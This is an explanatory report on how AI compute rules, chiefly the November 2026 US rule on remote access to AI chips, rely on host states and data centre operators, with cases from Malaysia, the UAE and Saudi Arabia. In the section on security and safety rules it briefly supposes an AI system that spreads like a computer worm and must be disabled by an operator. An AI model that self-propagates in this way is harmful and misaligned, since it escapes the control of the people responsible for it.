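# Delegating AI Oversight to Host States and Data Centre Operators

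## What does it mean to leave AI oversight to the host?

Some rules on artificial intelligence (AI) take effect only through a host, meaning the company that runs the data centre housing the chips or the government of the country where it is located. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule against a workaround in which firms based in China rent time on American AI chips in third countries, as Stan reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). A data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, drew attention that month. Tan noted in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) that, according to the New York Times, a local firm called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips there for Alibaba, which is headquartered in China. US officials have no right to enter a Malaysian building uninvited, so they depend on people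 in Malaysia to find out who is using the chips and to stop them.

YTL Power, the Malaysian group that owns the data centre, denies helping China obtain the chips and says it complies with Malaysian law and US trade controls, according to SoyaCincau's *YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs* (2026). Alibaba called the allegations "groundless", as Stanciuc reported in *Alibaba, Megaspeed's backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* (2026).

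### The parties

The *rule-maker* is the government or international body that sets a rule and wants it enforced. For the rule above, it is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls. The *host state* is the country where the data centre is located. The *data centre operator* is the company that runs the facility or rents out its computing power, and the *customer* is whoever uses that power, on site or over a network, including the developers of AI models. *Delegated enforcement* means that the host state, the operator or both do the checking, reporting or stopping instead of the rule-maker.

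"Operator" is ambiguous here because it can refer to several companies in one building. A landlord owns the hall, the grid connection and the cooling, and leases out space by the megawatt. A tenant fills the space with chips, which it may own or lease. A cloud provider sells access to those chips to customers who log in from elsewhere.

The companies around Speedmatrix show how long the chain of companies can get. Speedmatrix rented 18 megawatts at another Malaysian site from a landlord called DayOne, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed Malaysian unit following US chip curbs* (2026). Speedmatrix is a unit of Megaspeed, a Singaporean "neocloud", or firm that specialises in renting out AI chips. Reuters reviewed Megaspeed's internal records, which are summarised in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals*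 (2026). The records show about US$300 million in cloud agreements between Megaspeed's own Singaporean and Malaysian subsidiaries. They also show frequent dealings with Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean unit of Alibaba. These contracts may not all concern the same machines, but an arrangement built from them would run from a landlord to a Malaysian tenant, to the tenant's Singaporean sister company, to the customer's Singaporean subsidiary, and then to a parent company in China.

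Each company in such a line knows its immediate neighbours and perhaps nobody beyond them. DayOne's lease names Speedmatrix. But the US rule depends on where the customer's *ultimate parent* has its headquarters, as the law firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains, and that parent is at the opposite end of the line from the landlord. A rule that only requires "the operator" to know its customer doesn't specify which company has to know what.

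At the opposite extreme, one company fills every role. Meta and Google build data centres, own chips and train their own models on them. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that rules on companies that supply computing power should cover this internal use too, so that an AI company cannot escape them by saying it has no customers. However, the company would then be enforcing the rules on itself.

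The host state's position is weaker than the data centre's location suggests, because foreigners can own the chips, control the supply of replacements and employ the engineers. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) argues more generally that judging national control by where the data sits can overstate it, since real autonomy also depends on ownership and supply chains.

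### The go-between in regulation

Political scientists have a model for the host's position. The *regulator-intermediary-target model*, set out in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017), places an intermediary between a regulator and the target whose behaviour it wants to change. People usually picture regulation as involving only the regulator and the target. An intermediary is anyone who works with the regulator, directly or indirectly, to affect what the target does. It can be a for-profit certifier, an accounting firm, a campaign group that watches factories, or a state that gets other states to comply with a UN Security Council mandate. Intermediaries can also form chains, as when auditors check companies and an accreditation body checks the auditors.

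In the Johor case, BIS is the regulator, Malaysia and the landlord are intermediaries, and Alibaba is the target. Speedmatrix is harder to classify. It ran the chips and was well placed to know who used them, which would make it a natural intermediary, but the US government treated it as a target and put it on a trade blacklist. Abbott and colleagues expect such overlaps and use the three roles to sort out relationships that can blur in practice.

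Data centres differ in an important way from the basic model, in which the regulator picks the intermediary. A company that wants computing power picks its own host, pays it, and can go elsewhere if the host asks too many questions. Abbott and colleagues warn that an intermediary may become too responsive to a target that pays its fees, especially where the target can shop around. Their follow-up article, *Enriching the RIT framework*, also stresses how intermediaries are selected and by whom. A rule-maker that relies on hosts mostly has to work with the ones that customers have already chosen.

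### The tasks

A rule-maker can delegate anything from filling in a form to the power to punish. The table lists these tasks roughly from lightest to heaviest. Most of the parallels from other industries come from Heim and colleagues, and the one on food imports comes from Abbott and colleagues.

| Task | What the host does | A parallel elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Identify customers | Establishes who the customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the service (know-your-customer checks, or KYC) | Banks verify the identity of account holders |
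| Keep records | Stores who used how much computing power, and when | Telephone and internet companies retain customer data where national law requires it |
| Report | Passes information to the authorities, on request or unprompted | Cloud companies report child sexual abuse material |
| Secure the site | Guards the building, the network and the models stored there | Data centres with US defence or health data meet special security requirements |
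| Refuse service | Turns a customer away | Airlines deny boarding |
| Cut service off | Stops a customer who is already using the chips | Banks act to stop illicit flows of money |
| Inspect | Enters the site, counts chips, compares records with what is there | Private auditors monitor food imports for the US Food and Drug Administration |
| Punish | Fines, withdraws permits, prosecutes | Courts and licensing authorities do so in most fields |

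Keeping records and reporting look like one task and are worth holding apart. Heim and colleagues suggest that in many cases a provider should keep its records to itself and release them only under existing legal powers, such as a warrant, while regulators might demand a report without being asked for something like a very large training run. A rule-maker can therefore ask for complete records without receiving a constant stream of confidential business data. (They sort a provider's work into four roles: securing, record keeping, verifying and enforcing.)

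The tasks also differ in what they cost the host. Customers want a secure site, so large providers already spend heavily on security, but nobody pays a data centre operator to turn customers away. A host's good security therefore does not show that it will refuse a profitable customer.

A company can do most of the tasks on the list using only its contracts and its ability to cut off service. It can inspect a tenant's equipment too, if the lease allows it. Only a state can punish in the full sense or enter a building against the occupant's will. A host state can do the other tasks itself or order its companies to do them. The rule-maker can also work through both, with the host state directing the company.

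One example of such a chain began in November 2026, when the United States added Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other companies to its Entity List, which bars listed companies from buying advanced American technology without a licence. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that Malaysia then advised operators not to host, lease space to or serve the seven. DayOne told its banks that it would end its contracts with Speedmatrix within 90 days. Malaysia's advice may not have been the reason. The Business Times reports that DayOne went to its lenders immediately after the American listing, and the newspaper's sources attribute the move to DayOne's need to win back investors. DayOne's bank financing for its Johor sites had just reached 30 billion ringgit, about US$7.3 billion, according to Hsiao's *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing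 to MYR30 billion* (2026). A landlord with that much debt has reason to act before any official tells it to. The banks were probably part of this chain too, although no rule-maker had given them a role.

### Why computing power, and why somebody else

Modern AI needs data, algorithms and computing power, and regulators have taken most interest in computing power. Anyone can copy a dataset or a published algorithm, and nobody can take the copies back. Heim and colleagues give four reasons why the chips that supply computing power are, by contrast, a good target for regulation: a few companies dominate their supply, large clusters of them are detectable, their owner can exclude people from using them, and an inspector can count them. In 2024, when they wrote, training a large model meant gathering thousands or tens of thousands of chips at a single site. Technology is making it less necessary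 to keep the chips in one place, and the US rule of November 2026 already adds together data centres that are linked and work as one.

BIS measures computing capacity in *total processing performance* (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 2,000 × 8 = 16,000, and a thousand such chips have a combined TPP of 16 million. Adding up the TPP of every chip in a building gives the building's capacity, but doesn't show what the chips are computing or for whom.

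Large installations are also hard to move because they need power, cooling and fast connections. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) treats these as the binding constraint on where AI can run. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* summarises a census of chips in public clouds that found most of the advanced capacity in a small number of countries. A rule-maker that wanted the cooperation of host states would therefore need to approach fairly few governments.

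An export control on chips relies on some of these properties, but the exporting government makes its decision when the chips ship, and a customer can rent them years later from another continent. The company renting them out can still act then. It can restrict one customer without affecting the others, and it can identify the largest ones, since only a handful use enough computing power to build the most advanced models. Heim and colleagues see this as the advantage of working through providers, because it is more precise than stopping shipments and there are far fewer providers than banks under comparable rules.

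The plainest reason a rule-maker does not send its own people is jurisdiction. The United States can attach conditions to American chips wherever they go, and can withhold the next shipment, but only Malaysia has the legal right to send officers into a Malaysian building. A second reason is staffing. The US Food and Drug Administration uses outside auditors for food imports because it has too few inspectors, and an agency that had to watch data centres on several continents would face the same shortage. A third is local knowledge. A local official or landlord may know who is behind a newly registered company, or that a tenant's equipment left the building last month, while a foreign agency has only the paperwork. Abbott and colleagues group such advantages under two headings, expertise and operational capacity, the latter of which includes access to the target.

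An intermediary can also bring independence and legitimacy. Kuala Lumpur may accept a rule from Washington more readily if Malaysian officials apply it. Data centres look weakest on independence, because the proximity that gives a host its knowledge usually also gives it a stake in the business. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and some of the projects depend on demand from Chinese firms, according to Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026).

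The alternative to relying on a host is often relying on the AI developer's own claims, which also has problems. Governments get much of their information about advanced AI from the companies that build it, and Heim and colleagues point to growing incentives for those companies to obscure the results. A host with interests of its own can still be a useful second source, provided they differ from the developer's.

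### Security rules and safety rules

How much a host can do depends heavily on whether a rule concerns security or safety. *Security rules* govern who may use the chips and who can access what is stored on them. They include export controls and requirements to protect *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. *Safety rules* govern how developers build models, what tests they run before release, and how the models behave afterwards.

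A data centre operator can do a lot for security with things it already has, such as leases, payment details, access logs and locks, but rule-makers may not require it to. BIS created an export classification for model weights in January 2025, never enforced the rule that contained it, and formally removed it in November 2026, while tightening the rules on who may rent AI chips.

The host lacks most of the knowledge needed to check compliance with safety rules. Heim and colleagues think a provider could probably tell from billing and basic technical data whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and how much computing power the job has used. That would be enough to check compliance with a rule requiring developers to report training runs above a certain size. But the provider could not verify whether the developer ran a particular safety test, or what data went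 into the model, without access to the customer's code and data. Checking compliance with a safety rule that depends on those facts requires an inspector with access to the developer, whatever the host does.

The division is not absolute. The US remote-access rule is a security rule, but it exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, and applying that exemption requires knowing what the chips are used for. A host can also carry out safety decisions that it could not have reached alone. Heim and colleagues mention refusing to run an unlicensed model, which an operator could do with little more than the regulator's list of licences and a reliable way to match a model to it. They also mention disabling an AI system that spreads like a computer worm. The operator may be able to shut the system down, but somebody must first recognise the behaviour, and a landlord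 who sees only electricity and network traffic is badly placed to do that.

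## Which rules already make data centre operators the enforcers?

The heaviest duties on data centre operators come from US export control, which placed no such duties on them for most of the cloud's history. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to the export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients. Export rules govern things that cross a border, such as hardware, program code and technical know-how. A customer in Shanghai who sends a job to a server in Singapore and gets the result back has received none of these.

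The opinion became awkward after October 2022, when BIS began restricting AI chips for China. The restrictions came to depend on where the buyer or its parent company was headquartered, so a Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary needed a licence to buy an advanced Nvidia chip but could rent the same chip from a Malaysian company. In May 2025 BIS warned suppliers that they might need a licence if they knew a cloud company would train models for Chinese military or weapons purposes, but ordinary commercial renting continued.

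### The rule of November 2026

BIS closed much of this gap with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule regulates the chip rather than the rental, so anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced AI chip needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that it will go into a data centre providing a significant volume of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). BIS will judge applications case by case, so a licence is possible. Wiley reads the rule as narrowing, but not entirely overturning,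 the 2009 position.

An operator's liability depends on what counts as knowledge. The export regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a "high probability" that something is the case, and they let BIS infer that awareness from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts. An operator therefore does not protect itself by not asking who its customers are. It has a defence if it asked sensible questions and a customer deceived it convincingly, so an investigator would mainly look at the quality of those questions.

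The rule gives some guidance on those questions. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, covering any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. This duty is wider than the licence requirement. If a Singaporean cloud customer has a Chinese investor with a 20% stake, no licence seems necessary, because the investor is not the customer's parent. But the operator still has to find the stake and satisfy itself that the investor doesn't control the company in some other way. The rule also covers "indirect" access, so an operator that rents to a reseller has to consider the reseller's customers too.

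If licences were decided only at shipment, a data centre could evade the rule by opening with local customers and taking on a Chinese one a year later. The rule addresses this by using export law's definition of a "transfer (in-country)", which includes a change in how someone uses an item within the same foreign country, even if the item doesn't move. If a data centre starts providing computing power above the threshold to a covered company, BIS treats that as a transfer, and the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer must get a licence. Morrison Foerster add that this applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale, such as a firm that bought its servers second-hand. The rule also covers chips inside foreign-made machines, because it removes the exemption that export law often gives foreign products with only a small share of American content.

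These duties are clear enough for a company like Speedmatrix, which held the chips and dealt with the user. They are less clear for its landlord, DayOne, which may never have exported or transferred a chip. But the rule's preamble mentions the data centre's "owner" as well as its operator, and a cautious landlord would probably take that to include itself.

Operators that already served covered companies before the rule came out have 90 days from the effective date to get a licence, which means by 17 February 2027. They need the licence itself by then; a pending application is not enough. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions", in the rule's words. This threat works on an operator that wants to buy more chips and hardly at all on one that already has what it needs. (Shipments already on their way get a separate, conditional 30-day grace period.)

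The exemption for *commercial recommender systems*, the programs that choose which products or videos a user sees next, rests on BIS's view that they do not pose the same threat to national security. It spares some large and fairly harmless customers but can be hard to apply. For example, ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, runs recommender systems and also trains large language models. An operator renting to ByteDance would need a way to tell the two uses apart, or would have to take the company's word.

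### How much is 12 million?

A "significant" volume of computing power means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, which takes 758 of Nvidia's H200 chips to exceed. Each H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. (Nvidia advertises double that speed by using a shortcut for data with many zeros, which the TPP formula ignores.) If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest product of speed and bit length.

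| Nvidia chip | Operations per second (trillions) | Bit length | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Blackwell Ultra, as sold in GB300 racks | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 | 201 |

A GB300 rack holds 72 chips, so three racks are enough. The newest chip's TPP is high partly because it does 4-bit arithmetic very fast, which is more useful for running models than for training them. At the 16-bit precision common in training, 201 of these chips are about a third slower than 758 H200s. A fixed TPP limit therefore becomes somewhat stricter for training as chips improve at low-precision work.

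This limit is small by industry standards. Servers for 758 H200s draw about a megawatt. If covered customers used most of the space, Speedmatrix's 18 megawatts at DayOne's site would put it well over the limit, even after a generous allowance for cooling.

BIS says the rule is meant to "undermine" the ability of covered companies to train advanced models. The threshold looks about right for slowing them down but too high to stop them. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that the final training run of its V3 model in late 2024 took 2.788 million hours of chip time on H800s, a version of the previous Nvidia generation with about the same arithmetic speed as the H200. The same run would take roughly five months on 757 H200s, one fewer than the limit allows. That estimate leaves out the experiments before the final run, and V3 is far behind the models of late 2026, but a patient customer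 could still do serious work below the threshold.

Splitting the work across sites is an obvious way to stay under the limit. The rule partly prevents this by adding together *linked data centres*, meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator with ten connected halls cannot give a Chinese customer a hundred H200s in each and count them separately. Morrison Foerster suggest that companies with several sites check whether theirs might count as linked, and consider separating the computing power that serves covered customers from the rest. Separation can legitimately make the count clearer, but it could also keep each site under the limit.

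A customer can also spread its work across unrelated operators. If it rents 700 H200s from each of five companies, no single company necessarily sees more than its own 700. The five sites might count as linked if the customer joins them into one system, but only the customer would know about the link. Operators face a simpler version of the problem within one building, where several Chinese customers might each stay under the threshold but exceed it together. The rule's preamble refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and elsewhere for "companies", so a careful operator would add up the computing power of all these customers.

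### Chips sold directly to China

In January 2026, ten months before it restricted renting abroad, BIS issued a rule that made it easier for Chinese companies to buy some of the same chips. BIS now reviews applications to export H200-class chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and the H200 meets both limits. For each chip, exporters can ship to China at most half the total computing power they ship to American customers for use in the United States.

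The rule makes the Chinese recipient do part of the checking. The recipient must have know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access, and the licence application must include lists of remote users. A Chinese cloud company could therefore be screening its own customers for the US government, with no American official on the premises. It would have little reason to report honestly, especially as the Chinese government may well object to the arrangement.

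BIS seems to have been more confident about a different check. Before the chips leave for China, an independent laboratory in the United States must test them to confirm that they are no more powerful than the exporter says. The laboratory can measure a sample of the chips, but it cannot find out who will log in to them a year later, so the rule relies on the recipient for that.

Read together, the two rules treat buying and renting in broadly similar ways. A Chinese company needs its supplier to obtain a licence whether it buys H200s at home or rents more than 757 of them in Johor. This fits the aim given in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release for the November rule, which was to bring controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. ("Super intelligence" is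 the US administration's official term for AI.)

### What the industry objects to

Operators had no say before the November rule took effect. Johnson reports that BIS used its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to issue all 132 pages without prior notice or comment. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, four weeks before existing services need their licences, so an operator has to prepare for the rule as it stands even if it hopes for changes. Unusually, the press release names the Treasury Department and the National Security Council as the rule's authors, which leaves BIS to interpret and enforce a rule it did not write. The argument for skipping consultation is that months of warning would have given Chinese customers time to lock in contracts and suppliers time to ship. The 90 days and the comment period reduce the disruption, but they do not help an operator that signed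 a ten-year lease in reliance on the 2009 opinion.

That operator can also reasonably object that if renting out computing power was lawful before November, companies that did so should not be held liable. Morrison Foerster say the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. The dispute matters as much for cooperation as for past liability, because an operator that fears punishment for what it did in 2025 has a reason to withhold information about its customers in 2026, when BIS wants it to apply for a licence and describe them.

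The commercial objection is that customers will go elsewhere. In January 2025, Nvidia argued that the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a planned worldwide licensing system since formally scrapped by the November rule, would push buyers towards other countries' technology. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, favour some restrictions on China but warn that badly designed ones would damage American interests, and doubt that politicians have thought through the consequences. The November rule partly meets the objection because it applies to the chip wherever it goes. A Chinese customer that leaves an American cloud company for a Malaysian one faces the same licence requirement if the Malaysian company uses American chips. But a customer that can get enough Chinese chips can avoid the requirement, and a rule on data centre operators cannot prevent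 that.

Some early evidence, largely from press reports, suggests that the rule has disrupted business. According to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), some operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly looking for buyers for their Nvidia chips, and banks have paused lending to such projects. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers in Southeast Asia that they cannot ship servers already on order. The duties on operators are probably not the only cause. The same rule also requires licences for chips going to five countries, four of them in Southeast Asia, and the blacklisting of Megaspeed and its affiliates frightened lenders in the same month. But the reports suggest that operators and banks are treating Chinese tenants as a risk to get rid of, even though the rule only requires a licence.

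Smaller operators may object most to the checking. Heim and colleagues considered duties on cloud companies manageable partly because so few customers use enough computing power to build the most advanced models. That argument is weaker at a threshold of 758 H200s, because many ordinary businesses, universities and start-ups rent on this scale. The licence requirement applies only to customers with a parent in a covered country, but an operator has to check all customers of this size to find them. A higher threshold would mean fewer checks but would let Chinese developers train larger models. BIS has invited comments on the rule, and Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the method of adding up sites as subjects for comment.

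Another complaint is that the rule does too little. It applies to exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, so it does not cover chips that stay in the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can still lawfully build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. A Malaysian operator may fairly object that it must turn away a customer that an operator in Virginia can accept.

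The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that had passed the House of Representatives by November 2026, would give BIS a firmer legal basis. It would amend the 2018 Act so that BIS could control a foreigner's remote access to a chip directly, rather than through conditions on an export or transfer. That power could also cover data centres inside the United States. However, the bill would leave BIS to decide what operators have to do.

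### Who the customer is, or what it is building?

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have covered those domestic data centres. US cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to record customers' names, addresses, means of payment and the IP addresses they connected from, and certify each year that their procedures were in order. The proposal grew out of an order that President Trump signed in January 2021 against foreign hackers who rented American servers, and AI was added later.

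That addition came closer than either of the 2026 rules to making operators judge models. A cloud company would have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Because no one can know for certain what a model will be able to do before it exists, the department planned to publish technical conditions, and in practice the operator would have checked a training run against those. The Biden administration left office in January 2025 without issuing a final version, and President Trump revoked the 2023 order behind the AI reporting duty on his first day.

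California came closer to a law. Its legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, a bill mainly about the developers of very large models, with a section on companies that run *computing clusters*. The bill defined a cluster as machines on a fast common network capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. At the H200's 8-bit speed, this is 10²⁰ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵), or about 50,500 chips, some 67 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule. When a customer used enough of a cluster to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to:

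- identify the customer, its business purpose and its means of payment;
- assess whether it intended to train a covered model;
- log the internet addresses it used, and when;
- keep records for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request;
- be able to shut down promptly all the resources the customer was using to train or run models.

The shutdown duty was unusual because it concerned what happens after something has gone wrong, but it required only that the operator be able to carry out a shutdown. The operator did not have to decide whether a model had become dangerous. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which California adopted a year later, places its safety duties on developers and has no equivalent of the cluster section.

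European rules divide the work in a similar way. The EU's AI Act places strict duties on companies that provide general-purpose models posing "systemic risk", a status it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. These companies must test the model, reduce its risks, and protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. A developer that rents its chips can meet the last requirement only through its host, so the duty will tend to reach operators through contracts. The EU's NIS2 Directive requires cloud and data centre companies to manage cybersecurity risks and to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, extends comparable duties to data centres of a megawatt or more, which happens to be about the size of 758 H200s. Both measures require the operator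 to keep intruders out of a customer's system, regardless of what the customer is building there.

China requires more of its hosts. Its Cybersecurity Law obliges network operators, a term broad enough to include cloud companies, to keep logs for at least six months, stop the spread of banned information when they find it, and report it to the authorities. A host is therefore answerable for what passes through its machines as well as for who rents them. However, the duty concerns content, and a model that complies with political censorship can still be easy to misuse for a cyberattack. China's 2023 rules on generative AI put their main obligations on the company offering the service to the public, which must correct its model when it produces illegal material.

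Under these rules and proposals, operators mostly have to establish who the customer is. Fairly often they also have to establish how much computing power the customer uses, and occasionally what it is used for. The recommender exemption depends on purpose, for example, and the American proposals of 2024 would have had operators watch for large training runs. None of these texts requires an operator to judge for itself whether a model is safe. The Commerce Department's proposed report on models useful to hackers came closest, but the department intended to write the test itself.

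Lawmakers have limited operators' duties to roughly what operators themselves know, which is sensible but makes these rules less useful to a rule-maker. Under the November rule, a developer based in California could rent 100,000 chips in Johor and train a model without any safety testing, and the operator would have met its duties by confirming the customer's identity and ownership.

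## Which arrangements rely on host governments?

Published regulations set out operators' duties, but host governments have made many of their promises in unpublished agreements. The US government has made such agreements with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. Malaysia and Singapore apply their own laws and decide how much to help American investigators.

| Host state | What it has promised or done | Who checks | What the public can see | Main penalty |
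|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Runs its own trade controls; promised to align its security rules with American ones | UAE authorities and a resident US official | The US rule of July 2026 and its list of approved buyers, but not the 2025 framework | BIS can remove a buyer from the list or let its approval lapse |
| Saudi Arabia | Promised to protect American technology | BIS, partly through reports from the buyer | The size of the first approval and a summary of the agreement | BIS can refuse the next licence |
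| Malaysia | Requires permits for US AI chips leaving the country; advised operators not to serve blacklisted firms | The trade ministry and customs | The permit rule and the ministry's statements | Prosecution for breaking the permit rule |
| Singapore | Prosecutes breaches of its own law; offers to help with US checks | Police and customs, with US officials on agreed visits | An official account of its main investigation | Up to 20 years in prison for fraud |

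### The United Arab Emirates

The United States relies most heavily on a host government in the UAE. During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced a framework for cooperation on AI and a plan for a 5-gigawatt data centre campus there. The Commerce Department said the UAE would bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and protect US technology against diversion. The UAE also agreed to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those it would get. Reuters reported that preliminary terms would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group. Without the text of the framework, outsiders cannot tell what regulatory changes the UAE must make or which of its agencies is responsible for them.

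The US side of the deal with the UAE is public. On 10 July 2026 BIS issued a rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, that lets certain buyers in the UAE receive advanced AI chips without a licence. They are the UAE's government agencies, including its armed forces; G42 and its cloud company Core42; and Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries. State-owned corporations and government contractors don't qualify. Other companies can apply to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS says it will consider an applicant's ability to comply and its track record.

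American officials now vet each listed buyer once instead of vetting its purchases. The rule doesn't cap how many chips an approved buyer may import, which makes what happens after the chips arrive much more important. BIS gives two reasons for confidence about that stage. It calls the UAE a regional leader in running a strategic trade control system, which governs which sensitive goods enter, leave and pass through the country. It also keeps an export control officer there, who works with local authorities to monitor trade in sensitive American goods.

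Neither ground comes with numbers. The rule gives no figures for UAE inspections, seizures or prosecutions, though it does mention the UAE's military partnership against Iran and its investments in the United States, worth over $1 trillion. These may be good reasons to favour an ally, but they are not evidence that its customs service catches smugglers. BIS itself mentions the risk that illicit procurement networks will exploit the UAE's favourable status and its excellent transport links. (It expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year, and values the paperwork saved at $950.)

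The rule limits what approved buyers can do with the chips. The exemption applies only if the final recipient and all end users are on the list, so G42 cannot buy chips without a licence and pass them to an unlisted company in Dubai. It is less clear whether someone who only rents the chips over a network is an end user, because the export regulations describe an end user as a person who receives and uses the item. The remote-access rule of November 2026 fills part of this gap. Under the July rule, an approval does not override the part of the regulations that contains the remote-access rule. On a plain reading, G42 could buy 100,000 chips without a licence but would still need one to rent more than the threshold amount to a company headquartered in China.

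The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS announces otherwise. The government agencies and the eight American firms have no such deadline. BIS wants G42 and Core42 to become US companies by that date, and if they have not, they must apply again to stay on the list. This condition is odd for an arrangement founded on trust in the UAE. US courts and investigators could reach an American G42 more easily, and its owners would have more to lose from a breach, so the United States would need the UAE's help less often. The United States would still need that help to enter a building in Abu Dhabi if the company refused access.

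### Saudi Arabia

The Saudi arrangement gives the host less freedom. Saudi Arabia and the United States signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership in November 2025, during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington. The White House said it would give the kingdom access to American systems while protecting US technology from foreign influence. The Commerce Department then authorised G42 and Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

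At 60,000 TPP each, 35,000 chips come to 2.1 billion TPP, which is 175 times the amount of computing power that counts as significant for a Chinese customer under the November 2026 rule. But the quantity is fixed, and the department attached what it called rigorous security and reporting requirements, which BIS oversees. The department did not publish them. Humain's chief executive has also said the company won't buy equipment from Huawei, the Chinese technology firm, though this is the company's promise rather than the state's.

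Humain is allowed a fixed quantity of chips, so it has to apply to BIS again when it wants more, and BIS can then compare what the company reported with what it has learned elsewhere. G42 was in the same position until July 2026, when the UAE rule removed the limit. State ownership complicates the checks in both Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The Saudi government would be supervising a company that belongs to its own wealth fund and is central to its economic plans, so it would be enforcing an American condition partly against itself.

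### Malaysia

Since July 2025, Malaysia has used its own trade law to require a permit from the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (Miti) for anyone who exports, re-exports, tranships or transits a high-performance American AI chip from or through the country (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*). Giving customs false information about such goods is a separate offence. Importing the chips requires no permit, so the ministry examines chips when they leave the country but does not examine the buyers when the chips arrive. An official who wants to know whether any chips have gone missing has to start from customs declarations.

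The permit rule also doesn't cover renting, because the chips stay in Malaysia. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no indication that chips linked to the case involving Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, had been exported from Malaysia, according to The Star's *No sign AI chips taken out* (2026). Even if that is true, it doesn't address the New York Times's allegation about Alibaba, which concerned chips running in Johor. The prime minister's statement was also early, since AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026), published the day before, reported that the ministry and customs were still trying to establish whether the companies had re-exported any of their chips.

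Miti had visited data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant. When the case became public, it had to explain that the visits were routine monitoring and that it had never cleared the company of anything. It also reminded companies not to misrepresent their dealings with government agencies. A host government's inspection can evidently help the company inspected, which may treat it as official clearance whatever the inspectors looked at. A rule-maker that relies on such visits for reassurance would need to know what the inspectors were checking.

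The Malaysian Investment Development Authority (Mida) advised data centre operators not to serve seven companies a day after BIS blacklisted them on 23 November. Malaysiakini's *Mida orders data centre operators to block seven US-blacklisted entities* (2026) called this an order in its headline, but the ministry's own word was "advising", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms*. The difference would matter to an operator with a lease it wanted to keep, because disobeying an order can be an offence, while ignoring advice usually isn't. Mida's main job is to attract investors, which gives it influence over companies that want incentives for their next project, but also a reason not to frighten them.

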